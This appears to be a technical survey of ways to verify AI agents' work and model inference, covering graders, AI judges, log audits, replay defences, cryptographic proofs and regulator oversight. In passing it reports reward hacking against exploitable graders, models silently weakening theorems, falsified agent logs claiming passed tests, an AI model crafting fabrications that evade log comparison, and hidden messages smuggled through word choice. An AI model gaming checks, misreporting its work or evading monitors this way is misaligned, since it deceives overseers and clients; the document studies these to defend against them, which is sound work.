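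*The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests usually examine only the final code. An agent can pass by finding the original fix in the project's history or elsewhere. This matters to a client trying to measure the agent's ability, though it may not matter to one who only wants working code.

A second, stricter grader can reveal some gaming if its designers anticipated the trick. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models using an exploitable grader and kept a strict one for auditing. A higher pass rate on the first than on the second suggests that models have learned to satisfy the exploitable grader without solving the problem.

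Fuller specifications can replace test cases with rules that apply to every possible input. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a program that removes duplicates from a list. Their specification requires the output to contain no duplicates, keep every value in the original list, and add no new ones. Without the second rule, a program that always returns an empty list would pass.

AI has made such specifications much easier to use. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes using Claude Opus 4.6 to write a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof had taken the author several months by hand. But models sometimes weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove, without flagging the change. The client should therefore finalize the theorem before the agent starts and compare its hash with that of the theorem in the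 finished proof.

Someone still has to get the rules right. The lender could require each payment to settle the invoice named in its reference, but the agent is handling the 400 unclear invoices because many of their references are unreadable. Counting every doubtful invoice as unpaid would close the loophole but penalize honest borrowers.

### AI judges and human reviewers

An AI judge can assess qualities that a formula can't capture. Running the judge in a trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents the developer from substituting a more lenient one, but it doesn't make the judgment accurate.

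*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of markets in which agents hire and pay each other, tested judges on 120 answers. People had already rated 72 of the answers below the pass mark and 48 at or above it.

| Judge | Poor answers approved, out of 72 | Good answers not approved, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 | 25 |

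The judges that approved fewer poor answers also rejected more good ones. Stronger models may do better, and helpfulness ratings are less precise than a contract, but the trade-off matters to anyone whose payment depends on the score.

Adding judges may not help much. When the researchers required approval from both Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B, the number of poor answers approved fell only from 19 to 17. Gemma had not voted against either of those two answers. It had failed to return a usable vote. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then n judges reduce random error only as much as

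n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred judges are worth about 3.3.

People can review whatever the formal checks leave uncertain. In the invoice job, suppose the model made 15 mistakes, all among the 400 unclear invoices. An auditor who samples 50 of all 10,000 invoices has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one mistake. Sampling 50 of the 400 unclear ones raises the chance to about 87%. But the auditor would have to see customers' names and prices, and would miss any mistakes the borrower had hidden among the other 9,600.

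Expert review is slower still. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a result by Claude about the Riemann zeta function. Although Claude had supplied a formally verifiable proof, two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper and two outside experts examined it, a level of review that few clients could arrange for every job.

### Automatic payment

A weak acceptance condition does more harm when a contract releases money automatically. Typically, an evaluator approves or rejects the work, and the escrow holding the client's money may check only that the approval came from the right account.

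Sun and colleagues tested this with ERC-8183, a draft standard for such jobs on Ethereum. The work consisted of computing the hashes of documents, so a program could check every answer. They compared three ways of deciding whether to pay:

| Decision rule | Wrong submissions paid | Correct submissions paid |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from a designated account | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| Objective check by a program | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
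| The same check, which the worker can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

The objective check stopped every wrong payment, but half of the correct submissions went unpaid when the worker could not start the check. An evaluator that did not respond could delay payment until the client was refunded. Letting the worker start the check as well solved this problem.

In another test, eight models each hashed eight documents. All 64 attempts got the right result from their tools, although nine final answers broke the strict format. The researchers corrected the format and then replaced the hashes with different ones. The approval-based escrow paid for all 64 altered results without comparing them with the models' correct work, while the objective check rejected them all. None of the 12 systems and standards in the survey fully guaranteed that accepted work met its condition.

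When the work needs judgment, a contract can require evaluators to put down deposits. Suppose t evaluators must approve, and each loses a deposit b with probability q after a false approval. Bribing them is unprofitable if

b > g / (tq),

where g is the briber's gain. With a gain of $100,000, two evaluators and a 10% chance of losing the deposit, each would have to put down more than $500,000. Deposits also don't prevent honest evaluators from making the same mistake.

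The lender would face this risk if a contract raised the borrower's credit limit whenever a valid proof showed fewer than 40 overdue invoices. The borrower could move fifteen payments to older invoices, prove a count of 37 and receive the money before anyone looked at the table. The lender would have a chance to notice if it held back part of the loan until an auditor had sampled the unclear invoices.

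## Missing, repeated and selected runs

Evidence has coverage if it includes every relevant action and run. None of the mechanisms described so far guarantees this. Each one authenticates what the borrower hands over, so the borrower can still mislead the lender by choosing what to hand over.

### False counts with valid evidence

As before, 52 invoices are overdue and the borrower wants to report 37. The borrower could do so in at least three ways without forging anything.

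The borrower could leave invoices out. Suppose it has 10,500 but enters only 10,000, and 15 of the missing 500 are overdue. The borrower's signature is still valid, the processor attests to the agreed script, the zero-knowledge proof verifies against the Merkle root, a notary has signed the bank's replies, and the result meets the acceptance condition. These checks all pass because they cover only the 10,000 invoices in the file.

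The borrower could resend its proof from last month, when the count really was 37. A lender that already has that proof might notice, but a new lender would not.

The borrower could also run the job ten times and send only the lowest count, with a full set of proofs for that run. This is possible if the model chooses its words partly at random, because the count then varies from run to run. If one run in ten gives 37 or less, ten runs have a 65% chance of producing at least one such count, and 22 runs have a 90% chance. The agreed checking script would reject some of the model's errors, but it would accept a run in which the model happened to match payments to older invoices.

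### Why signed logs can refute a claim but not support it

Zhao and colleagues prove that no number of signatures can show that a set of records is complete. Their example is a firm that claims a person approved every external email its agent sent. The same argument applies to a borrower that claims every run in October counted fewer than 40 overdue invoices.

1. The borrower writes and signs its own records. It may leave out a run, but it never records one that did not happen.
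2. An independent party, such as the bank, accurately records whatever passes through its service, and the borrower cannot change those records.
3. A sound rule answers "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Otherwise it answers "undecidable".
4. Two different histories can leave the same records. In one, the borrower made a single run, which gave 37. In the other, it made nine more runs, which all gave 45 or more, and left them out of its log. No independent record shows the difference.
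5. The rule reads the same records in both histories, so it must give the same answer. "Supported" would be wrong in the history with ten runs and "contradicted" would be wrong in the history with one, so the answer has to be "undecidable".

Signatures and hash chains do not reveal the nine omitted runs, because every signed entry is the same whether or not those runs took place. The same is true of a hash of the log left with the lender, and of the attestation and zero-knowledge proof for the run that gave 37.

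One authenticated record of an October run that counted 52 refutes the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder because it requires evidence that would have looked different if any such run had happened.

Some refutations also depend on a complete record. In the email example, the mail gateway's records can show that an email went out, but to show that it was never approved, the auditor needs the complete log of the server that issues approvals. An email that appears in the gateway's records but not in the agent's log does not by itself prove a violation by the agent, because other people use the same account.

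The assumption that the borrower never invents a run makes the claim easier to support, because even more histories would fit the same records without it. The assumption about independent parties matters more in practice, because a bank can make mistakes or collude. Zhao and colleagues constructed their email case and did not test the method in a real audit.

### An experiment with 28 false logs

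Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, on the logs of coding agents. The software that runs an agent's tools, called a harness, usually also writes the agent's log. The researchers added a hash chain to the log of one harness, aider, and then made aider falsify the log as it worked. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model had not written, saying that every test had passed.

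The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This was bound to happen, because the chain covers whatever aider writes, true or false.

A separate process logged the traffic between aider and the model, and the programs and files on the machine. Comparing this log with aider's own exposed all 14 omissions, as text found only in the separate log, and all 14 fabrications, as text found only in aider's. The comparison raised no alarms on 28 unaltered aider logs.

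These were easy cases, with one harness, short logs and two kinds of falsification that the researchers had chosen themselves. They went on to harder tests, in which they altered copies of other logs:

| Test | Alterations detected | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with a second company's model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with a third company's model, using rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
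| The other two harnesses, using the same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the first row makes the comparison look more accurate than it is, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those logs. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115. The tests with fixed rules are therefore better evidence.

An AI model that had been given the rules also tried to insert 100 fabrications without detection. All 65 that contained new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the log succeeded. A one-line repair, made after the first 50 attempts, caught all of the next 50.

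The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used harness, which had dropped some of the model's tool calls from its own log in 19 of 28 runs. Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second one. When asked whether logs were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 objected to 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and to 5 of the 13 faithful ones.

The results apply less well to the invoice job, because each task lasted at most seven minutes and the design assumes that whoever runs the machine is honest even if the harness is not. The borrower runs the machine and so could falsify both logs. The lender would need a copy that the borrower cannot change, such as the model provider's. In the test with three harnesses, the provider's copies matched the outside log for all 708 model calls. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned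 copies of only 426 of 584 calls, all of which matched.

The outside log also covers only the runs that pass through it. It would show if a reply were missing from one of those runs, but not if someone had made nine more runs on another computer without using the log.

### Random numbers and timestamps against replay

The lender's random number, which rules out old attestations, can also rule out old zero-knowledge proofs if the borrower has to include it in the public part of the proof. A new signature on last month's proof would show only that the borrower signed it this month.

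If many lenders will rely on the same proof, the number can come from a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. Including the beacon's number in the proof shows that the borrower made the proof after the beacon published the number. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding beacons or timestamps to VET. A timestamp shows only that the proof existed by a certain date, so the proof could be much older.

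A recent proof can still use old data. The borrower could run the script again on last month's file, with last month's date. The lender should specify the date used to calculate each invoice's age and require new replies from the bank. An old file would then do little harm, because invoices issued since last month cannot yet be more than 90 days old.

### Allowing one result per job

A random number does not stop the borrower from choosing among ten runs, because all ten can include the same number. The borrower has to commit to the job before it can know the result:

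1. The borrower sends commitments to the invoice file, the script, the prompts and the model.
2. The lender records them as the only commitments for this job.
3. The lender sends a random seed, which determines all the model's random choices.
4. The borrower runs the job and returns the result by a deadline.

The borrower must commit before it receives the seed. Otherwise, it could try different prompts or reorder the invoices until the count was low enough, and then commit to that version.

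*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reports a similar problem in proofs that check only a random sample of a model's computation. If a hash of the provider's own commitment determines the sample, a dishonest provider can falsify part of the computation, see whether the sample would expose it, and start again if so. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. The provider would therefore need about 100 attempts, or just over a second, to get past a check that catches it 99 times out of 100.

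Lim and Yong's remedy is to accept exactly one commitment per request before anyone can know the sample. Retries must not give the provider another chance. In the invoice job, a borrower that dislikes its result could claim the machine crashed. The lender should then require a new run with the same commitments and seed, which should give the same count.

A repeated run may not give exactly the same output, because machines round differently. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a provider and a verifier ran models with a shared seed, and more than 98% of the tokens matched. Where the tokens differed, usually only two or three were possible. If 2% of the 400 invoice answers were that close, the borrower could choose between possible answers for about eight invoices. A zero-knowledge proof of an integer model would remove this freedom, because integer arithmetic allows only one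 answer.

When another company hosts the model, it may control part of the randomness. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes proofs for commercial model services in which a random number from the customer prevents replay. Under this design, the provider can still try several random numbers of its own and keep the reply it prefers.

A verifiable random function could prevent this. The provider uses a secret key to compute a random-looking output from an input, along with a proof that the output is correct. According to *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026), each input has at most one output with a valid proof. If the provider publishes its public key first, and the input consists of the job number and the lender's random number, the provider has only one valid output to use as the seed.

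The lender could also accept that results vary, ask for ten runs with ten agreed seeds, and use the median. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) recommends similar rules for companies that explain automated decisions. It also warns that even if an auditor reproduces the declared runs, the company may have done others that it didn't declare.

Under the four-step procedure, the borrower can still make as many private runs as it likes, and those runs remain uncovered. This lender will accept only one result, so it doesn't need them covered, and the procedure adds no other party to trust. The borrower could still go through the procedure with several lenders and show an insurer only the best result, so the insurer should insist on its own seed.

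### Counters, provider logs and gateways

A rule about which result counts is not enough when omitted actions, such as payments or emails, matter in themselves. Someone other than the borrower has to record those actions.

The bank could number its replies to the borrower. If the lender receives numbers 1 to 211 and 213 to 400, the borrower has withheld number 212. The bank also has to sign the total, or the borrower could drop the last few replies unnoticed. A total of 4,000 would suggest ten runs, but a borrower could hide repeated runs from this count by saving the bank's replies and reusing them. The model provider's count is more informative, because each new run needs new answers from the model. The borrower could still hide runs from either count by using a second account, unless the bank or provider reports on all of the customer's accounts.

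*Notarized Agents* proposes that services encrypt their signed receipts and publish them in a public log. The log's operator could still withhold some of them. If the log holds 20 receipts for an agent and the operator returns only ten, all ten pass every check. The paper suggests three remedies: the log's operator can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the agent's owner can download the whole log, or services can publish each receipt in several independent logs. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts.

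By contrast, Basu describes the NabaOS receipts as complete because the runtime writes one for every tool call. That does not help the lender, because the borrower controls the runtime.

A single gateway can cover many services if, as Kodathala suggests, only the gateway holds the agent's keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes such a component. It gives each request a higher number than the last and attaches the latest hash of its log. The bank and the model provider then hold hashes that the borrower cannot change, so deleting a record later would leave a mismatch. Regular signed messages also show when the component was switched off.

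Ganesan has published a design but not a full implementation. The component cannot confirm actions that need no key, such as editing a local file or running the matching script. The design also assumes that nobody with administrator rights on a local machine is hostile. The borrower has those rights on the machines in its own office, so an outside company should run the gateway.

The agent must also have no way around the gateway. In their test with three harnesses, Dai and colleagues ensured this by giving each run a network whose only exit was through the logging program. No other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The lender could rely on such a set-up for the agent's outside actions, but would have to trust the gateway company to keep an accurate log and block every other route.

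| Who keeps the record | What it could expose | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The bank | Hidden payment lookups | Runs that reuse saved replies |
| The model provider | Extra runs with its model | Runs with another provider or a local model |
| A gateway company | Hidden calls to any outside service | Local actions, and runs on another machine |

All three records shift trust to an outside party, which is still an improvement if that party does not benefit from a low count.

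### Invoices that never entered the file

None of these records would show the 500 missing invoices, because the agent never handled them. Even the bank's complete list of payments would not help much, since overdue invoices have not been fully paid.

The lender needs a list of sales from someone other than the borrower, such as a delivery company's record of shipments. Zhao and colleagues point out that auditors test for missing entries by starting with outside evidence and looking for the matching record in the company's books. The lender could choose deliveries at random and ask for a Merkle proof that each one's invoice is in the file.

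If each invoice corresponds to one delivery and 500 of 10,500 invoices are missing, a sample of 60 deliveries has about a 95% chance of including at least one with no invoice. If the borrower leaves out only the 15 overdue invoices, the chance falls to about 8%. If the lender samples only deliveries more than 90 days old, and there are 2,000 of them, the chance rises to more than a third. Invoices for services have no delivery record, so the lender would have to ask the customers.

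## The cost of monitoring agents continuously

The lender in the invoice job wants evidence for one count and can wait an hour for it. A company that monitors agents all day needs evidence for thousands of steps, and some methods of producing it cost over a thousand times as much as others.

### One million tokens of agent output

Suppose an agent writes a million tokens in 4,000 steps of about a kilobyte each. At FlashProve's published rates, and ignoring its limit of 1,024 tokens per request, generating the proofs would take about 2.5 hours on one H100. The 977 proofs would fill 18 gigabytes. Checking them one at a time on 24 processor threads would take 4.6 hours. Checking 24 at once would cut that to about 14 minutes, if the computer has enough memory.

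Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that a rival system takes 92.5 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 to prove a request of 4,096 tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents. That is about $2.50 an hour. If an H100 cost the same per hour, proving a million tokens with FlashProve would cost about $6.30.

FlashProve's rate includes the prompts, however. Counting only reply tokens, a million would take about seven hours, 2,800 proofs and $18.

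Solberg points out that the proofs also leave gaps. The optional setting that checks a whole reply can accept text that wasn't the model's top choice. FlashProve doesn't check random draws or detect when someone has cut a reply short. If the model wrote "Paid, but the bank later reversed the transfer", a provider could deliver only "Paid" with a valid proof.

Sable covers the random draws, the decision to stop and every token of the reply. A million tokens of prompts and replies would cost about $16 on the 32-billion-parameter model that Solberg tested.

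Hardware attestation adds much less to the cost because the model runs only once. FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as a model needs to read the same text, which implies that a model reads a million tokens in roughly two minutes on one H100. According to Karvonen and colleagues, models often read three to five times as fast as they write, so writing a million tokens would take 6 to 11 minutes and cost 26 to 44 cents. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode slows a well-configured system by 1 to 3%, which adds about a cent. They also found that it did not increase energy use and took up a fixed 700 megabytes of each GPU's memory.

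Receipts cost even less, since 4,000 of them would take under two seconds of processor time at the speeds measured for the Agent Flight Recorder. Anchoring them on a low-cost blockchain would add about nine cents, but the client can store the latest hash itself for free.

| Evidence for a million tokens | Added computing time | Data | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | Under 2 seconds on a processor | 2 MB | Under 1 cent |
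| Hardware attestation, well configured | 4 to 19 seconds on a GPU | One report per session | About 1 cent |
| Hardware attestation, unpatched software | 2 to 4 minutes on a GPU | One report per session | 9 to 17 cents |
| FlashProve, counting prompts and replies | 2.5 hours on a GPU | 18 GB | $6.30 |
| FlashProve, counting replies only | 7.1 hours on a GPU | 52 GB | $18 |
| Sable, counting prompts and replies | 6.3 hours on a GPU | 34 GB | $16 |

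These estimates combine different models and GPUs, so small differences between rows mean little, but no reasonable correction would remove the gap between cents and dollars. Even at FlashProve's lower figure, proving the output of 1,000 agents that each write a million tokens a day would take about 105 H100s running around the clock.

Proofs also have to cover the tokens an agent reads. If tool results add three tokens for every token the agent writes, an agent that writes one million tokens needs proofs covering four million. Long conversations raise the price further. Sable took 398 seconds for 16,384 tokens, only 8% more per token than for 4,096, but attention already made up about half of the work at the longer length. At 100,000 tokens, the same prover would need about 3.5 times as long per token as at 16,384, or roughly $60 per million tokens.

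Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a model's secret weights. At one proof per 4,096 tokens, continuously monitoring the 1,000 agents would produce that many in about two hours.

The client must also accept an integer version of the model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions. Its versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard exams, so converting to integers may matter little in practice.

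### Checking a random sample

A verifier can avoid most of this cost by checking only some of the steps:

1. The operator builds a Merkle tree over all the steps and sends the root.
2. The verifier picks steps at random.
3. The operator supplies the records of those steps, their Merkle paths and whatever evidence the two sides agreed on.

If a fraction f of the steps is false, the chance that n checks find at least one false step is

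1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That chance is about the same for four million steps as for 4,000. Proving 300 short requests with FlashProve would take about 48 minutes on an H100 and cost $2.

The operator must commit to its records before the verifier picks which 300 steps to check. Otherwise it could carry out only those steps honestly and invent the rest or, if it never committed, replace a false record when the verifier asked for it.

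Even if all 300 checks pass, up to about 1% of the steps, or 40 out of 4,000, could still be false. That may be tolerable if each false step is a slightly worse answer from a cheaper model, but not if one of them sends the customer database to a stranger. A sample of 300 has only a 7.5% chance of including that one step, and the verifier would have to check 3,800 of the 4,000 steps to raise the chance to 95%.

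The verifier should therefore check every payment, deletion and outgoing message, and sample the rest. This works only if the operator labels the steps correctly. An operator could record a payment as a lookup, but the bank's own records would show the payment.

Penalties can make sampling more effective. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes randomly checking companies that run open models for others, rewarding valid work and penalizing invalid work. If a provider saves one cent by faking a reply and the verifier checks one reply in 100, any penalty above $1 makes faking unprofitable on average. A penalty does little against a hijacked agent, or against an act whose damage exceeds what the operator could pay.

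### Rerunning the model

The verifier can run the model again instead of asking for a proof. This takes less time than the original run, because the verifier can feed the model the prompt and the existing reply together. But honest runs can differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen-3-235B, always choosing the most likely token, gave 80 different replies to the same prompt in 1,000 runs.

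Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that GPUs are not inherently random. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical results. When a model gives different outputs for the same input, the cause is largely the way servers group customers' requests. Special software can remove this effect on fixed hardware, which lets the verifier require an exact match. When the provider and the verifier use different GPUs or software, the check has to tolerate small differences.

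TOPLOC does this by comparing values inside the model. Rounding disturbs small values more than large ones, so the provider records only the largest values in the model's last layer. It encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (about 8 megabytes for a million tokens) instead of 262 kilobytes. The verifier recomputes the values and checks that they are close enough to the recorded ones. In tests on three models and thousands of replies, Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The check ran up to 100 times faster than generation.

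Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single threshold misses smaller changes such as quantization, the rounding of a model's weights to save memory. More fundamentally, they write, fingerprints of this kind show that the model processed the text but not that it generated it. A provider could write "paid" itself, run the genuine model over that text and record perfect values.

Their own method, DiFR, checks the choice of words. The provider and the verifier share a random seed, and each possible token i gets the score

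zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score, T is the temperature (which controls how random the output is), and gᵢ is noise that the seed determines. The model picks the token with the highest zᵢ. Suppose the verifier calculates 2.4 for "unpaid", 2.3 for "paid" and −0.8 for "unclear". If the provider reported "paid", the gap of 0.1 could come from rounding. If it reported "unclear", the gap of 3.2 could not. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with runs on hardware it trusts.

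Given 300 tokens from the original model and 300 from a 4-bit version, DiFR's score ranked the two batches correctly more than 999 times in 1,000. A variant that compares compressed internal values needed only two tokens. Smaller changes took more data. Detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 took a few thousand tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, and the same change was hard to detect for a larger Qwen model when the honest runs came from two types of GPU.

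The 400 invoice replies together contain enough tokens for the verifier to detect a substituted model. A single altered reply could go undetected, because one token usually carries too little information to show that it was changed. The verifier also needs the weights, the prompts, the replies and the seed. A closed model therefore can't be checked this way unless the provider lets someone else hold the weights, and whoever runs the check will see the borrower's invoices.

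### Checking a few paths through the network

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the work for both sides. The provider commits to every value the model calculated for a reply. The verifier picks one output value at random and asks for all the values that fed into it, together with the weights. It checks that

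aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the chosen value, aᵢ are the values that fed into it, wᵢⱼ are the weights and φ is a fixed function. It then picks one of the aᵢ at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt. Checking isolated values would be weaker, because the differences between two models usually appear only in the later layers. A path always passes through those layers.

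Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a proof with zkLLM, but the evidence was larger, at 1.7 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test always distinguished models that behaved very differently, and it withstood several attempts to construct false values. These results are only experimental, and a more ingenious attack might succeed. The mathematical guarantee covers only the use of a substantially different model. The verifier doesn't need the whole model, although each check reveals some of its weights and internal values.

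Anchuri and colleagues also describe refereed recomputation, in which two servers run the same model. If their answers differ, the verifier asks both for their results at the midpoint of the computation. If those match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this for 20 rounds narrows a million steps to one, and the verifier recomputes only that step. The method identifies the correct answer whenever at least one server is honest, but it doubles the computation and reveals the prompts to both servers. The servers must also calculate in exactly the same way, or rounding differences could make two honest servers disagree.

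### Hidden test tokens in an encrypted prompt

Checks like these can sometimes keep the prompt private. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that let a provider run a model on an encrypted prompt. The customer hides three test tokens at random positions in the prompt and arranges for the model to process them separately from the rest. A trusted party has already calculated what the genuine model returns for those tokens, so the customer only has to compare the results.

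Honest runs differed from the expected values by at most 10.91 on the researchers' scale. The smallest difference for a dishonest run was 471, from a model trained for one extra step. With a 100-token prompt, a provider has about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing all three positions.

It can still cheat a little. If it leaves one random token out of the calculation, it escapes detection about 97% of the time, but saves almost no computation. If it leaves out half the tokens, its chance of escaping detection falls to about 12%.

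The method requires the model's weights to be public, and running a model on encrypted text is slow. On one pass of Llama-2-7B, a variant of the method was about 15 times as fast as zkLLM, the best zero-knowledge system Pal and colleagues considered. Newer systems have probably erased that lead. Solberg reports that Sable is 40 to 64 times as fast as zkLLM per parameter and token, though it doesn't hide the prompt.

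### Comparison of the mechanisms

The costs in this table are for a million tokens over 4,000 steps unless otherwise noted. The figure for web proofs assumes a separate session and a half-kilobyte request for each step.

| Mechanism | Claim proved | Party trusted | Data the verifier sees | Delay | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipts | The key holder recorded this step and nobody changed it later | The key holder | Hashes, tool names and times | Microseconds per step | Under 1 cent | Available |
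| Hardware attestation | The agreed program produced this output | The chip maker and whoever holds the machine | Hashes and the result | About 0.1 seconds per report | About 1 cent if well configured | In production |
| Web proof | A named service returned this reply | The notary | The parts the operator reveals | About 0.6 to 5 seconds per call | 120 GB of uploads | Beta |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a script or acceptance condition | The committed data give this result | Nobody, if the proof system and script are sound | The result | Minutes | About 17 minutes on a laptop per billion processor cycles | Usable for small programs |
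| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | The committed model produced this text | Nobody, if the proof system is sound | Prompt and reply | Minutes | $6 to $18 | Prototype |
| TOPLOC | The agreed model processed this text | Whoever reruns the model | Prompt, reply and weights | A rerun | About 9 cents | Tested on three models |
| DiFR | The replies fit the agreed model and seed | Whoever reruns the model | Prompt, reply, seed and weights | A rerun | About 9 cents | Open-source software |
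| Path checks | A very different model did not produce this output | Nobody, if the experiments hold up | Prompt, reply, some weights and internal values | Milliseconds to commit | 1.7 MB per check | Research |
| Refereed recomputation | One server's answer is correct | At least one of two servers | Prompt, reply and one disputed step | A second run, then a short dispute | About 26 to 44 cents | Research |

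A client can also combine them, for example by keeping receipts for every step and asking for proofs of a random few.

### A client with a nightly job

Suppose the lender wants a new count of overdue invoices every night. Proving all 400 model replies would cost about $2.60 a night, or $960 a year, which is little compared with a large credit line. Proving only a random 60 would take around ten minutes and, if the provider had falsified 15 of the 400, would catch at least one about 92% of the time.

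In practice the lender would struggle to buy such proofs. A rerun is easier to arrange if the borrower uses an open model. If the model always picks the most likely token, DiFR works without the provider's help, so an auditor trusted by both sides could check the replies for a few cents.

But the borrower can lower the count without tampering with the model. Replies signed by the bank and a checking script with the right rules are more useful to this lender than a proof of which model read the invoices. The script still has to run where the borrower can't interfere. A confidential machine in an outside data centre meets this requirement at little extra cost.

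A client whose agents send emails or make payments also needs a gateway that can block these actions, because a proof may arrive minutes after the action has taken place.

### A laboratory watching its own agents

An AI laboratory already has the weights, prompts and replies, so the loss of privacy that makes reruns awkward for the lender hardly matters. A separate team could rerun a random sample of replies on its own machines, which would expose a faulty server or an employee who had quietly changed the model. Karvonen and colleagues mention one such fault, a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded its models' output for weeks before anyone identified it.

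DiFR also mentions a parallel study by Roy Rinberg, one of its authors, and colleagues, which uses the same method to detect hidden messages. Someone who controls a server could smuggle out stolen data by choosing particular words where the model would normally choose at random. If the seed fixes those choices, there is little room for a hidden message.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, singles out proof of which model version is running as technically feasible and commercially useful. Such proof could also help a laboratory protect itself against insiders. Anthropic lists internal security among the uses of FlashProve.

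Attestation can also help before a model runs. In work on confidential computing, Anthropic suggests that model-loading software might one day require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that checks whether requests are dangerous. The classifier could still make mistakes, but an intruder could not simply switch it off.

The cryptography makes it harder for an agent or an employee to alter the transcripts before they are reviewed, provided the agent can't reach the signing key. The laboratory still needs a person or another model to read them and judge whether the agent behaved well.

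### Regulators and approved models

A regulator could keep a list of commitments to the models it has approved and ask for zero-knowledge proofs that a random sample of replies came from approved models.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sketches rules that the United States, China and other countries might agree on. Developers would commit every saved version of a model, and the software around it, to at least one independent body. They would need approval before using a system, even internally. The rules would also require models to keep their written reasoning readable. A proof could show that an approved model wrote that reasoning, but not that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

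Finding undeclared models is harder. A developer could submit valid proofs for its approved model while running another in a data centre the regulator doesn't know about. Inspectors would therefore need to account for the developer's chips as well as the model's replies.

### Verifying a training run

Limits on AI development would apply mainly to training. The EU's rules, for example, treat 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a threshold for closer regulation, but regulators rely on developers to report the total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking training with zero-knowledge proofs:

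1. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, its initial weights and the training data.
2. During training, it publishes Merkle roots of selected intermediate results at every step, while a device on the network records hashes of the traffic between servers.
3. The auditor signs the final value of this record, and only then does anyone reveal the random seed that picks the steps to check.
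4. For each chosen step, the developer repeats the calculation and proves that it matches the commitments and the recorded traffic.

The proofs would cover the arithmetic that GPUs actually perform instead of an integer version of it. Because the developer proves only a sample, the estimated overhead is 2 to 10% of the training cost, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that overhead comes from making the GPUs give repeatable results. An earlier estimate put proving training at about 500,000 times the original work. But the new range excludes the cost of generating the proofs, and nobody has measured the overhead on a full system.

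The main alternative is special hardware, such as processors or network cards with built-in verification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that a few companies control the designs, so the hardware is a poor basis for an agreement between countries that don't trust those companies. They also expect it to take six to ten years to develop and deploy, compared with about three years for a working version of their own system.

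The objection about time is persuasive if the three-year estimate holds, but the researchers list 13 unsolved problems. Their proposal also needs its own hardware, because without the network device a developer could publish consistent commitments for a training run that never happened. That device, a passive recorder owned by the auditor, is much simpler than a new processor, but it can't record traffic between GPUs inside one server. The design also doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models. Some of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, so a first version would miss an important part of what regulators want to limit.

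### Whether logs and audits are enough

Most AI services still offer ordinary logs, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Hardware attestation is already in production too. Google's Private AI Compute, for instance, gives a server credentials only after checking the server's attestation.

Sceptics argue that proofs of inference take a lot of computation to address a fairly unusual kind of fraud. If an agent claims to have read files it never opened, its report is false but still genuine model output, so a proof would certify it. A second log kept by a separate process exposes many false records and takes very little computation. An auditor can also question employees and notice that a rule makes no sense.

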